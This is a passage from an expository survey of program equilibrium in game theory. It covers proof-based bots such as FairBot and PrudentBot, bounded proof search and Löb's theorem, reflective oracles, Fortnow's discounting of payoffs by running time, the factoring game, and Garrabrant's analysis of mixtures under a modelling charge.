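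The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Critch and colleagues list calculating such proof lengths as an open problem.

The two budgets may differ. In Critch's version, a program with budget m searches proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. The opponent's code includes its own budget, so a proof about the opponent has to mention that number. If E is proportional to n, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough, and an opponent of 1,000 characters adds 7 million characters to the limit. Critch proves that two such programs cooperate whenever both budgets exceed some threshold, even if one is a billion times the other. The program with the smaller budget only needs a proof that a suitable short text is among those the other program checks, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the larger search.

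Duclaux and colleagues replace Critch's assumptions with a specific proof system, called S, and verify the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written to the researchers' design by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. About 96,000 of the lines prove the bound on step 3. This bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is much weaker than a proportional bound but suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. If we ignore the constants, k stays above (log₂ k)¹⁶ only after it passes about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound.

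The formal work also uncovered a mistake. Critch and colleagues state that DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large budget it defects against everyone. The sentence it tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects", so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this sentence and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects whatever its opponent does.

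### When a search fails

To predict that DupocBot will cooperate, one must show that a suitable text exists, whereas predicting that it will defect requires showing that none of the roughly 100ᵏ texts is suitable. Checking them all always works, but the record may be far longer than k characters. So a program that fails to find a proof within its budget has not proved, within that budget, that none exists.

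Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding a proof would therefore make the proved statement false, but a sound system can't prove false statements. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, which means that "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

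DupocBot against CupodBot is a similar case. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left the question open. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they must act differently, but this isn't a proof because the proof checker might treat the symbols for the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by designing S to treat the actions alike. S adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof in S gives another proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and turns the statement DupocBot searches for into the one CupodBot searches for, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

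If both proof searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So both searches fail, and with equal budgets DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates at every k, for payoffs of 3 and 0. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot never finds a proof of it. Raising k for both programs doesn't help, because it also lengthens CupodBot's search, which DupocBot would have to prove fails.

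This proof depends on the symmetry of S, which other pairs of programs lack. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, its search fails at every budget, so it cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but it would need a short proof that a search of the same size fails. It is unknown whether such a proof exists.

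Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question in logic. For each n, S can prove that none of its own proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Proving this takes at least nᶜ characters for some constant c above zero, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. If DupocBot found its proof against CupodTrollBot, then about k characters would be enough to rule out contradictions of length about k. Their largest table covers twelve programs. They settle 69 of the 78 pairings, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

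### PrudentBot

Against CooperateBot, DupocBot with a large budget gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The second search fails when the opponent is CooperateBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

FairBot should pass both tests, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it passes the second. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so to prove that no such proof exists, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with its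 own copy, and no opponent can exploit it.

In Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version, both searches use S and the same budget. This version still defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copy depends on the open question about contradictions. Keeping the stronger system for the second search would probably avoid this, because the extra axiom is short and rules out contradictions of every length.

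### When a proof-based program meets a simulator

Alice might submit DupocBot while Bob submits the ε-grounded FairBot, which occasionally cooperates at once and otherwise copies its opponent. Oesterheld proves that these two programs cooperate. Let G be the statement that Bob's program is certain to cooperate with Alice's.

If G has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does Bob's program, either immediately or by copying DupocBot. So □G → G, and by Löb's theorem G has a proof. DupocBot therefore cooperates, and so does Bob's program. Oesterheld's argument leaves out the budget, but a real DupocBot would need a budget large enough to find the proof.

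Bob's program starts at most one simulation, because DupocBot doesn't run anything in return. The argument never uses the random move, so it also works for ε = 0. The plain simulator, which never halts against its own copy, halts and cooperates against DupocBot. The simulation may take a very long time, though, because it includes DupocBot's whole proof search.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so there is no proof that it always defects against it. Oesterheld's version searches for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, however, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot still cooperates a tenth of the time, as it does against DefectBot.

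Oesterheld's final result also covers CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If ε and θ are small enough, any two of DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. Two designers who want robust cooperation therefore don't have to agree on a method. CliqueBot, however, defects against all four.

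### Opponents that resist proof

Apart from their speed, the main objection to proof-based programs is that many programs are too complex for anyone to prove much about them. Cooper and colleagues raised this objection about large neural networks. DupocBot defects against an opponent whose cooperation it can't verify, and if that opponent defects in response, both players get 1 instead of 2.

Critch and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that an opponent made of "spaghetti code" earns no reward from DupocBot, because this gives designers a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to check. But designers who can't make a program transparent without making it much worse can't respond to this incentive, so they lose DupocBot's cooperation.

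The objection is weaker for programs that one can run to the end because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a successful simulation proves what a program does. If a tangled program finishes in a million steps, a record of those steps proves its output, and a large enough budget covers the record. But such programs lack a proof much shorter than the run. The difficulty is greatest when an opponent's run includes DupocBot's own search, because the record would then have to contain that search too.

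Critch and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require certainty that its opponent will cooperate. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When q is at least one half and the budget is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 if q is 0.95. The variant can handle opponents that choose randomly, but it still needs a proof about the probability.

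### Answers that arrive only in the limit

A budget guarantees that a program halts, but it leaves some questions about the program's opponent unanswered. One can also ask what it would take to answer them all. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a reflective oracle, an idea from 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can query this one with "does this program, on this input, cooperate with probability above p?", even if the program in question consults the same oracle.

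The argument against Referee in the first section also rules out an oracle that always gives definite answers. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself cooperates with probability above one half, then defect if the answer is yes and cooperate if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. When queried about whether a probability is above p, a reflective oracle must answer yes if it is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. In this case the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program cooperates with probability exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

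A program can use the oracle to predict what its opponent will do without running the opponent's code. It first checks whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is above one half, then checks one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries determine the probability to within about 0.001. If a program might never halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the available actions, so that every program's action probabilities sum to one.

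Two programs can each use a reflective oracle to cooperate with the same probability as the other. The oracle gives both programs the same consistent answer, but its rules require only that the two probabilities be equal. Mutual defection meets that requirement as well as mutual cooperation does, so the rules don't favour cooperation as Löb's theorem does.

With such an oracle, players can also choose best replies to opponents who are choosing best replies to them. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies from the class they face. In ordinary game theory, players' beliefs about each other are hard to make consistent.

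No program can compute all the oracle's answers in finite time, but Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct answer. The halting problem is limit-computable too. A solver can guess that a program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right for every program, but while the program is running, nobody can tell in general whether the guess is final. A player using a limit-computable oracle can act on the latest guess at any time, but has no general way to tell how far it is from the correct answer.

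## Payoffs that shrink with running time

DupocBot can search for a proof for 10²³ years and still earn its player a payoff of 2, because running time doesn't affect payoffs in the program games of the last three sections. In 2008, Fortnow proposed reducing payoffs as running time increases, in a paper published the following year. Each player submits any program, including one with loops, and each program can read both source codes. A player whose program answers after t steps gets δᵗ times the ordinary payoff, where δ is slightly below 1. Economists use the same formula for people who value a dollar next year a little less than a dollar today.

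Fortnow has in mind a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², but the effect is easier to see with δ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, where each step removes a millionth of the remaining payoff. The table shows how much is left of the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation. For comparison, it also shows the payoff under a deadline of a million steps and under a fixed deduction of 10⁻⁶ per step.

| Steps | Discounted payoff | Payoff with a deadline | Payoff with a fixed charge |
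|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 2 | 1.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.736 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.736 | 0 | 0.999999 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00009 | 0 | −8 |

A player who runs one step past a deadline loses the whole payoff, but under discounting an extra step barely reduces it. Fortnow's blog post *Discounted Time* (2008) objects that the usual time limits in computer science count an answer after an hour as a success and an answer after 61 minutes as a failure. Discounting also reduces the payoff at the same rate throughout a run, so a program that needs another 1,000 steps loses 0.1% of its remaining payoff whether it has just started or has already run for a million steps.

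### What a program that never halts earns

A player whose program never halts gets zero, the limit of δᵗ as t grows. If the opponent's program halts, the opponent gets the highest payoff its chosen action could get against any reply, discounted only for its own program's running time. Against a program that loops forever, DefectBot gets 3 and CooperateBot gets 2, each minus a tiny discount.

As with a fixed charge per step, two simulators still call each other forever, but neither player has a reason to submit one, because each gets 0 and could get almost 1 by switching to DefectBot. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting at once gets about 1 or more against any opponent, so a program that never answers is always a bad choice. Fortnow can therefore allow such programs, which Tennenholtz had to exclude by banning loops.

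The rules also stop blackmail by a program that defects against cooperators and loops forever against defectors. Cooper and colleagues need a separate condition to exclude this program. With Fortnow's payoffs, CooperateBot's player can switch to DefectBot, which earns 3 while the blackmailing program loops and earns 0.

### Fortnow's folk theorem

Folk theorems describe which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. Fortnow's folk theorem covers plans in which the players coordinate their random choices. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to the match, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get 0. Tossing one coin to decide for both gives each an average of 1.5. If they randomize independently and want equal payoffs, the most they can get is 0.75 each.

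The programs in Fortnow's proof let them toss the coin together:

1. Before the match, each player picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into their program.
2. Each program compares the opponent's source code with the text it expects, ignoring the place that holds the random digit.
3. If the text is as expected, the program reads the opponent's digit. It chooses the opera if the two digits are equal and the match if they differ.
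4. If the text is not as expected, the program runs the opponent's program on the actual source codes, waits for its action, and picks the reply that leaves the opponent with the least.

Neither player can bias the coin. If Alice picks her digit at random, the digits are equal half the time, whatever Bob writes. The players use longer strings for other probabilities. For example, three digits each allow any multiple of 1/8. Fortnow adapts this technique from work by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet on commitments.

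Suppose Bob submits some other program. If it chooses the match, Alice's program detects this by simulation and chooses the opera, so Bob gets 0 instead of almost 1.5. The simulation is always accurate because programs in this model are deterministic, and players can randomize only when they choose a program. If Bob's program tries to simulate Alice's, the two simulate each other forever and both players get 0. Alice's payoff here doesn't affect the equilibrium, which requires only that Bob can't gain by switching.

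The theorem applies to any two-player game with finitely many actions and no negative payoffs. Each player has a minimum, which is the most they could secure against an opponent who sees their move before replying, and each must be able to get more than that somewhere in the game. If a plan for choosing the actions jointly gives each player at least their minimum, then for any margin of error, however small, some δ below 1 allows an equilibrium whose average payoffs are within that margin of the plan's. Fortnow calls the minimum the "pure minimax", but a punisher who replies to a known move can hold the deviator down to the maximin, which is sometimes lower.

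In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Alice wins $1 if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 if they differ. Tennenholtz's programs can't run their opponents, so their best punishment is to choose heads or tails at random, which still leaves a deviator with 50 cents on average. Since the payoffs always add up to $1, an even split is the only equilibrium outcome. Fortnow's programs can run their opponents, so they can predict which side a deviator will show and leave the deviator with nothing. This lets them sustain an uneven split, such as 90 cents for Alice and 10 cents for Bob, apart from the small discount for running time.

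Tennenholtz's theorem also leaves out the shared coin toss in the opera example. But it holds for any number of players and gives the planned payoffs exactly, while Fortnow's is for two players and gives the payoffs only approximately.

These programs are narrow in the same way as CliqueBot, as Barasz and colleagues object, and a stray space does even more harm here. Suppose the plan in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation, and Bob's program contains an extra space. Alice's program detects the mismatch, simulates Bob's program, finds that it cooperates, and defects, so Bob gets 0. If both programs contain an extra space, each simulates the other forever and both players get 0, whereas two CliqueBots that differ by a space would get 1 each.

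### Saving time by skipping the check

When both players follow the plan, the check always finds the expected text, so Bob might be tempted to save time by deleting it and cooperating immediately. But deleting it changes his source code. Alice's program then simulates his, finds that it cooperates, and defects.

If the check takes 1,000 steps and δ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, Bob gets 1.998 by keeping it. Without it, he gets 0 if his program cooperates and about 1 if it defects. Keeping the check is better as long as it takes fewer than about 693,000 steps, at which point discounting has halved the payoff. The threat of punishment therefore makes dropping the check unprofitable, much as counting rounds was unprofitable for memoryless tit-for-tat players in the repeated game.

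The protection fails if δ is too low. For a check of 1,000 steps, δ must be above roughly 0.9993. At δ = 0.999, two programs that complete the check get only 0.74 each, and either player would do better with DefectBot, which gets almost 1. Fortnow's theorem guarantees only that some δ works for a given plan and margin of error. Plans with finer probabilities need longer random strings, which take more steps and so require a δ closer to 1.

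In some games no δ is close enough. Fortnow gives an example in which Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right.

| Alice's move | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Alice 1, Bob 5 | Alice 1, Bob 4 |
| Down | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

Suppose Alice and Bob plan to toss a coin between up-left and down-right, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 3 on average. Alice can always get 1 by playing up, however Bob tries to punish her. A program that plays up at once therefore does better than one that reads Bob's code first, even if it saves only one step. The same problem affects every other way of reaching these payoffs, and Fortnow shows that no equilibrium comes close to them. This is why his theorem requires that each player be able to get more than their minimum. In Tennenholtz's model, reading the opponent's text does not reduce payoffs, so programs can reach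 them, with Bob always playing right and Alice playing up two-thirds of the time.

A δ near 1 also isn't enough if the planned action is itself hard to compute. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. In ordinary game theory, both players play perfectly. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² and a billion steps per second, a guaranteed win that takes more than 77 minutes of computing is worth less than resigning immediately. Unless somebody finds a fast way to play perfectly, perfect play is not an equilibrium. Fortnow expects, but doesn't prove, that players will search a few moves ahead, estimate who is winning, and stop when further search would lose more to discounting than it is likely to gain.

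### Naming the largest integer

In one example, two players each name an integer. The player with the larger number wins 100, and if the numbers are equal, each player wins 50. If running time doesn't reduce payoffs, the game has no equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by naming a larger number.

Fortnow's programs solve this too. Each one names 1 if the opponent's source code is as expected. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and names one more than the result. A player who switches programs either loses or never halts, so both players keep these programs and get almost 50.

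Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, analyse the same game with programs that can't read each other's source code. The players can compete only by writing longer numbers, and each digit takes time to write. In one equilibrium, both players write a number so long that discounting reduces their payoffs to almost nothing. Neither can gain by naming a larger number, because that would take at least as long. Fortnow and Santhanam find that, as the discount for each step approaches zero, every equilibrium that works for all combinations of the players' discount rates leaves both with nothing, whereas each gets almost 50 when the programs can read each other's source code.

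### The factoring game

Fortnow and Santhanam's main example is a game from Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai's *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. If computation is free, Bob always wins, because a program can factor any number by trying all possible divisors. In practice, Alice can quickly write down a long random number that Bob may be unable to factor in a reasonable time. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use the game to show why costs matter, and their own model subtracts a cost for each strategy from the payoff.

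Fortnow and Santhanam discount the payoffs instead. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Each step of computation reduces Alice's payoff by a fraction α and Bob's by a fraction β, so after t steps Alice keeps (1 − α)ᵗ of hers. These discount rates are close to 0, whereas Fortnow's δ was close to 1. Bob's program sees Alice's number but not her source code.

Alice's impatience limits how long her number can be. With α = 10⁻⁶, writing 50,000 binary digits at one digit per step reduces a winning payoff from 2 to 1.90. Writing a million digits reduces it to 0.74, which is worse than sending the number 2 and losing at once. Bob therefore faces a number with at most about 1/α digits, and factoring it is worthwhile for him only if it takes at most about 1/β steps.

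Fortnow and Santhanam set β = αᶜ, where c is a constant greater than 1. If c = 2, Bob has time for about a trillion steps when the number has up to about a million digits. In general, he is limited to a number of steps that is about a fixed power of the number's length. Computer scientists call such a running time polynomial and use it as their standard definition of feasible computation. Who wins therefore depends on whether factoring is feasible.

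Fortnow and Santhanam define a uniform equilibrium. The programs read the discount rates as input, so Alice can use a single program that chooses longer numbers when her rate is lower. A pair of programs is a uniform equilibrium if each player's gain from switching to any other fixed program shrinks to zero or below as both rates approach zero. The limit represents computers becoming ever faster.

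They prove two theorems. In both, Alice can generate her random numbers in any way that takes time proportional to their length.

- Suppose that, however Alice generates her numbers, some polynomial-time method factors nearly all of them. Then for every sufficiently large c, all uniform equilibria give Bob 2 and Alice 1 in the limit.
- Suppose that for some way of generating the numbers, no polynomial-time method factors even a fixed fraction of them, however small, at infinitely many lengths. Then for every c above 1, some uniform equilibrium gives Alice 2 and Bob 1 in the limit.

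In Alice's winning equilibrium, she sends a random number with slightly fewer than 1/α digits, and Bob immediately gives up and gets 1. To see why Bob can't do better, suppose some program earned him 1.1 on average at arbitrarily low discount rates. He gets more than 1 only when the program finds the factors, and runs that take much longer than 1/β steps earn almost nothing. A noticeable share of runs must therefore find the factors within a polynomial number of steps. Stopping the program after that many steps would give a polynomial-time factoring method, which contradicts the assumption.

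The two theorems don't quite cover every possibility. Neither would apply if the best fast method factored half of Alice's numbers. They also don't settle whether factoring is hard. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google announced in November 2026 that its AI system Cogentic had found a proof of a better guaranteed running time for factoring, which would be the first improvement since 1992. The new running time would still be longer than polynomial.

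### Two ways for Bob to win anyway

Even if factoring is hard, the game has another uniform equilibrium, in which Bob wins. He submits a program that factors any number by brute force, and Alice sends the number 2. A long number wouldn't help her, because Bob's program would eventually factor it and she would still get a payoff of 1. Bob never has to compute for long, because the number Alice sends is short.

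In their slides, Fortnow and Santhanam call this equilibrium spurious because Bob's threat isn't credible. If he received a long number, he would do better to give up than to keep working while his payoff shrank to nothing. They argue that Alice moves first and can choose the equilibrium she prefers. Their argument is reasonable if Bob can change his program after seeing the number, but not if he has already committed to it.

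Ruling out such threats formally is difficult. Pass and Halpern point out that a threat to act badly can be credible if the program that makes it is simpler than any program that always acts well. If using a more complicated program reduced Bob's payoff, he might keep the brute-force one instead of adding instructions for when to give up. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) identifies another obstacle. A threat is made within a single game, but the usual definition of computational hardness applies to a sequence of ever larger problems.

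For any particular α, Bob could also win by submitting a program with a lookup table of every number Alice might send and its factors. Finding an entry takes about as many steps as reading the number. Fortnow and Santhanam define a strong uniform equilibrium, which must withstand programs like this that are tailored to each discount rate. They prove that Bob wins in every such equilibrium if β becomes negligible compared with α.

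For numbers of up to a million binary digits, the table would need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, so no physical computer could hold it. Discounting reduces payoffs according to a program's running time, but not its size or the work of writing it. The ordinary uniform equilibrium excludes the table only because a single fixed program can't contain all the larger tables needed as α approaches zero. Fortnow and Santhanam also consider limiting the size of Bob's program to a power of 1/α. Alice then has a winning equilibrium unless circuits of polynomial size can factor a fixed fraction of the numbers.

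### Patience and computing power

Fortnow uses the same δ for both players, but Fortnow and Santhanam give each player a separate rate, partly because some people are more patient than others. A code-breaker may be willing to wait much longer than someone who wants to send a message.

The rates would differ even between equally patient players, because the discount applies per step and computers run at different speeds. Suppose Alice and Bob both lose half their payoff each second they wait. If Alice's computer performs a million steps per second and Bob's performs a trillion, her discount rate is about 10⁻⁶ per step and his is about 10⁻¹². A step reduces Bob's payoff by about a millionth as much as a step reduces Alice's, because it takes a millionth of the time.

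The value of c therefore depends on the players' computers. When Bob's computer is no faster than Alice's and he is equally patient, α and β are equal, and Alice has a winning equilibrium if factoring takes more than roughly linear time on average. A larger c gives Bob more steps, so factoring must be correspondingly harder for Alice to win. The difference in speed affects who wins but not whether a program halts.

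### Positive payoffs and the value of zero

Discounting penalizes delay only if payoffs are positive. In the prisoner's dilemma that Halpern and Pass use, both players get −3 if both defect. Under discounting, a player who defects after a long delay loses less than 3, and one whose program never halts gets 0. Two DefectBots are no longer in equilibrium, because either player would rather submit a program that runs forever. Fortnow and Santhanam avoid this problem by considering only games with positive payoffs.

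Adding a large enough constant to every payoff would make them all positive. In ordinary game theory this changes nothing, but here it changes how much computation is worth doing. In the standard prisoner's dilemma with δ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, players keep using a check that leads to mutual cooperation as long as it takes fewer than about 693,000 steps. If each payoff is 100 higher, mutual cooperation gives each player 102 and mutual defection 101, and the limit falls to about 9,900 steps. The benefit of cooperating is still 1, but each step now reduces the payoff by about 50 times as much. Applying the model therefore requires knowing the value of each outcome relative to never finishing, as well as relative to the other outcomes.

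A payoff of zero for the player whose program never halts fits the discounting formula when payoffs are positive, because they shrink toward zero as running time grows. The other player's payoff is more arbitrary. Suppose Alice cooperates at once. She gets 0 if Bob's program defects after 10³⁰ steps, but almost 2 if it never halts, and no one could tell which payoff she should get by watching the first 10³⁰ steps.

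Fortnow notes that his folk theorem also holds if a player facing a program that never halts gets the worst payoff for their action instead of the best. The proof needs only that players who switch to a program that never halts get less than they would have under the plan.

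## When modelling the opponent has a price

Fortnow's programs keep checking each other's text even though every step reduces the payoff, because a player who deletes the check changes their program's text, and the opponent's program then punishes them. FairBot doesn't punish a player for deleting the check. It responds only to what its opponent does, so it treats an opponent that cooperates without checking the same as one that checks first.

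Suppose reasoning about the opponent lowers a player's payoff by m, the modelling price. Two FairBots cooperate, and each player gets 2 − m. If Alice switches to CooperateBot, Bob's FairBot still cooperates and she gets 2, so two FairBots are not in equilibrium for any positive m. Bob then does best by switching to DefectBot, which gets 3 against CooperateBot, and Alice's best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. Two CliqueBots can remain in equilibrium when m is small, because a player who drops the comparison no longer matches the other program, which then defects. FairBot's choice depends on whether its opponent cooperates, regardless of how the opponent decides. This lets it cooperate with programs different from itself, but it also means FairBot can't make them model their opponent.

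The ε-grounded FairBot has the same problem. Suppose each player pays m for every simulation run to determine their program's action, and Bob submits the grounded program with ε below 1/2. Before charges, no program that halts against his can give Alice more than 2. CooperateBot gives her 2 and simulates nothing. If she also submits the grounded program, with ε = 0.01, she pays for 99 simulations on average, which leaves her with 1.01 at m = 0.01. She can reduce the charge by raising her own ε, but it is lowest at ε = 1, where her program always cooperates without simulating and is therefore CooperateBot.

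### A mixture that survives the charge

Scott Garrabrant analysed this problem in a post on the forum LessWrong. He assumed at first that DefectBot would be the only equilibrium, but found a much better one in which the players choose their programs at random.

Garrabrant uses the proof-based programs of Barasz and colleagues, which may consider proofs of any length, and subtracts m from a program's payoff for each level of reasoning. CooperateBot and DefectBot don't reason about the opponent, so they lose nothing. FairBot loses m. PrudentBot loses 2m, because checking that its opponent defects against DefectBot takes a second level. The table shows what each program does against the others and its payoff before the deduction.

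| Program | Charge | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0 | defects, 1 | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 0 |
| FairBot | m | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2m | defects, 1 | defects, 3 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |

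If m is below 1, the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, the best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to either CooperateBot or DefectBot is DefectBot. So if each player picks a single program from these four, the only equilibrium is for both to pick DefectBot.

Now suppose Bob picks at random, submitting CooperateBot with probability c, PrudentBot with probability p, and FairBot otherwise. Alice's average payoffs, after the charge, are:

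- 2(1 − p) with CooperateBot, which gets 2 except against PrudentBot
- 2 − m with FairBot
- 2 + c − 2m with PrudentBot, which gets an extra 1 against CooperateBot

Alice will randomize among the three only if they do equally well. CooperateBot and FairBot do equally well when 2p = m, so p = m/2. FairBot and PrudentBot do equally well when c = m. The remaining probability, 1 − 3m/2, goes to FairBot. If both players use this mixture, each gets 2 − m on average.

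With m = 0.1, each player submits CooperateBot 10% of the time, PrudentBot 5% and FairBot 85%, and gets 1.9 on average. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 in 10% of matches and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. In general, DefectBot gets 1 + 2m, so it does worse than the mixture when m is below 1/3.

CooperateBot saves the charge of 0.1 but loses 2 whenever it meets PrudentBot, which happens 5% of the time, so the saving and the loss cancel. PrudentBot is charged 0.1 more than FairBot and recovers it by exploiting the 10% of opponents who submit CooperateBot. Two levels are therefore enough, and no further program is needed to punish FairBots for failing to punish CooperateBots, nor another to punish anyone who doesn't use that one, and so on. Little cooperation is lost, since CooperateBot meets PrudentBot in only 1% of matches and both programs cooperate in all the others.

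Two other equilibria are bad and give each player 1. In one, both always submit DefectBot. In the other, each submits FairBot with probability m and DefectBot otherwise, so FairBot meets another FairBot just often enough to make up for its charge. Garrabrant shows that if m is below 1/4, the game with these four programs has no other equilibria. One of his readers found another equilibrium, using all four programs, for m between 1/4 and 1/3. At m = 0.3 it gives each player 1.6, compared with 1.7 from the good mixture.

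### Could a cleverer program do better?

Garrabrant proves that the good mixture does not fail when players can choose programs outside this small sample of four, at least if those programs are of the same proof-based kind.

PrudentBot already behaves as well as possible against the mixture. It exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot, which no program can exploit. A better program would therefore have to behave almost as well with less reasoning. The only programs that do no reasoning are CooperateBot and DefectBot. A program with one level of reasoning would have to cooperate with FairBot, its most common opponent, and defect against CooperateBot, since otherwise it would do no better than FairBot.

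No such program X exists. If Peano Arithmetic proved its own inconsistency, it would also prove that FairBot finds a proof of anything it looks for, and so cooperates with everyone, just like CooperateBot. X has only one level of reasoning, so its choice depends on what Peano Arithmetic proves about its opponent, and it would have to treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike. PrudentBot uses a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. That system could prove that X treats the two differently, and therefore that Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This is equivalent to the stronger system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

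Garrabrant also believes that two DefectBots are the only equilibrium without randomizing, whatever proof-based programs the players may choose, but he has proved this only for the four programs. The general claim would follow if every program that cooperates with an opponent reasoning to its own depth also cooperated with some opponent reasoning one level less. A player could then always reduce the charge by switching to the shallower program.

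### Populations that go round in circles

Players won't necessarily reach an equilibrium just because one exists. Garrabrant simulated a large population in which each program's numbers grow in proportion to its average payoff against randomly chosen opponents. The good mixture was unstable, with small disturbances slowly spiralling outwards. He checked this only by simulation, but it also follows from the standard equations for such a population. At m = 0.1, the population's distance from the mixture grows by nearly a fifth with each turn of the spiral.

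For small m, the population ended up in a large cycle from almost all the starting points he tried. Most of the time, the population consists almost entirely of FairBots. CooperateBots avoid the charge, so they slowly multiply until they are common enough for PrudentBots to spread by exploiting them. Once CooperateBots are rare again, PrudentBots are still charged for a second level of reasoning that gains them almost nothing, so FairBots replace them and the cycle restarts.

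DefectBots could also exploit the CooperateBots, with no deduction for modelling. But they get only 1 against FairBots and PrudentBots, where PrudentBot gets 2. The payoffs in the table imply that PrudentBot does better than DefectBot whenever FairBots and PrudentBots together make up more than 2m of the population, or 20% at m = 0.1.

A population of DefectBots is stable against a few newcomers, but FairBot newcomers start to gain once their share exceeds m, their share in the second bad equilibrium. This threshold is a tenth of the population at m = 0.1 and a hundredth at m = 0.01, which fits Garrabrant's finding that as the charge falls, fewer starting points lead to universal defection. In a second simulation, newcomers joined a small population one at a time, and each permanently chose the best reply to the programs already there. Successive newcomers kept switching among CooperateBot,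 FairBot and PrudentBot, and never chose DefectBot unless the population had started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the same kind of population model to program games with no penalty for reasoning, and find that it can lead to cooperation there too. In their experiments, populations end up cooperating more when the programs can learn more about each other. Without the penalty, FairBot and CooperateBot do equally well together and neither displaces the other. The penalty gives CooperateBot the small advantage that starts Garrabrant's cycle.

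### What should the charge measure?

Garrabrant's FairBot may consider infinitely many proofs, so m can't be its running time. Instead, m is a penalty for the program's structure, and it is the same against every opponent. Some of his readers objected that a realistic penalty would depend on the length of the proof or on the opponent's code. Proving that CooperateBot cooperates should be much easier than proving that another FairBot does.

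That correction hardly matters. If reasoning about CooperateBot carries no penalty and the other penalties stay the same, the same calculation at m = 0.1 gives a mixture of 9.1% CooperateBot, 4.5% PrudentBot and 86.4% FairBot, with an average payoff of 1.91.

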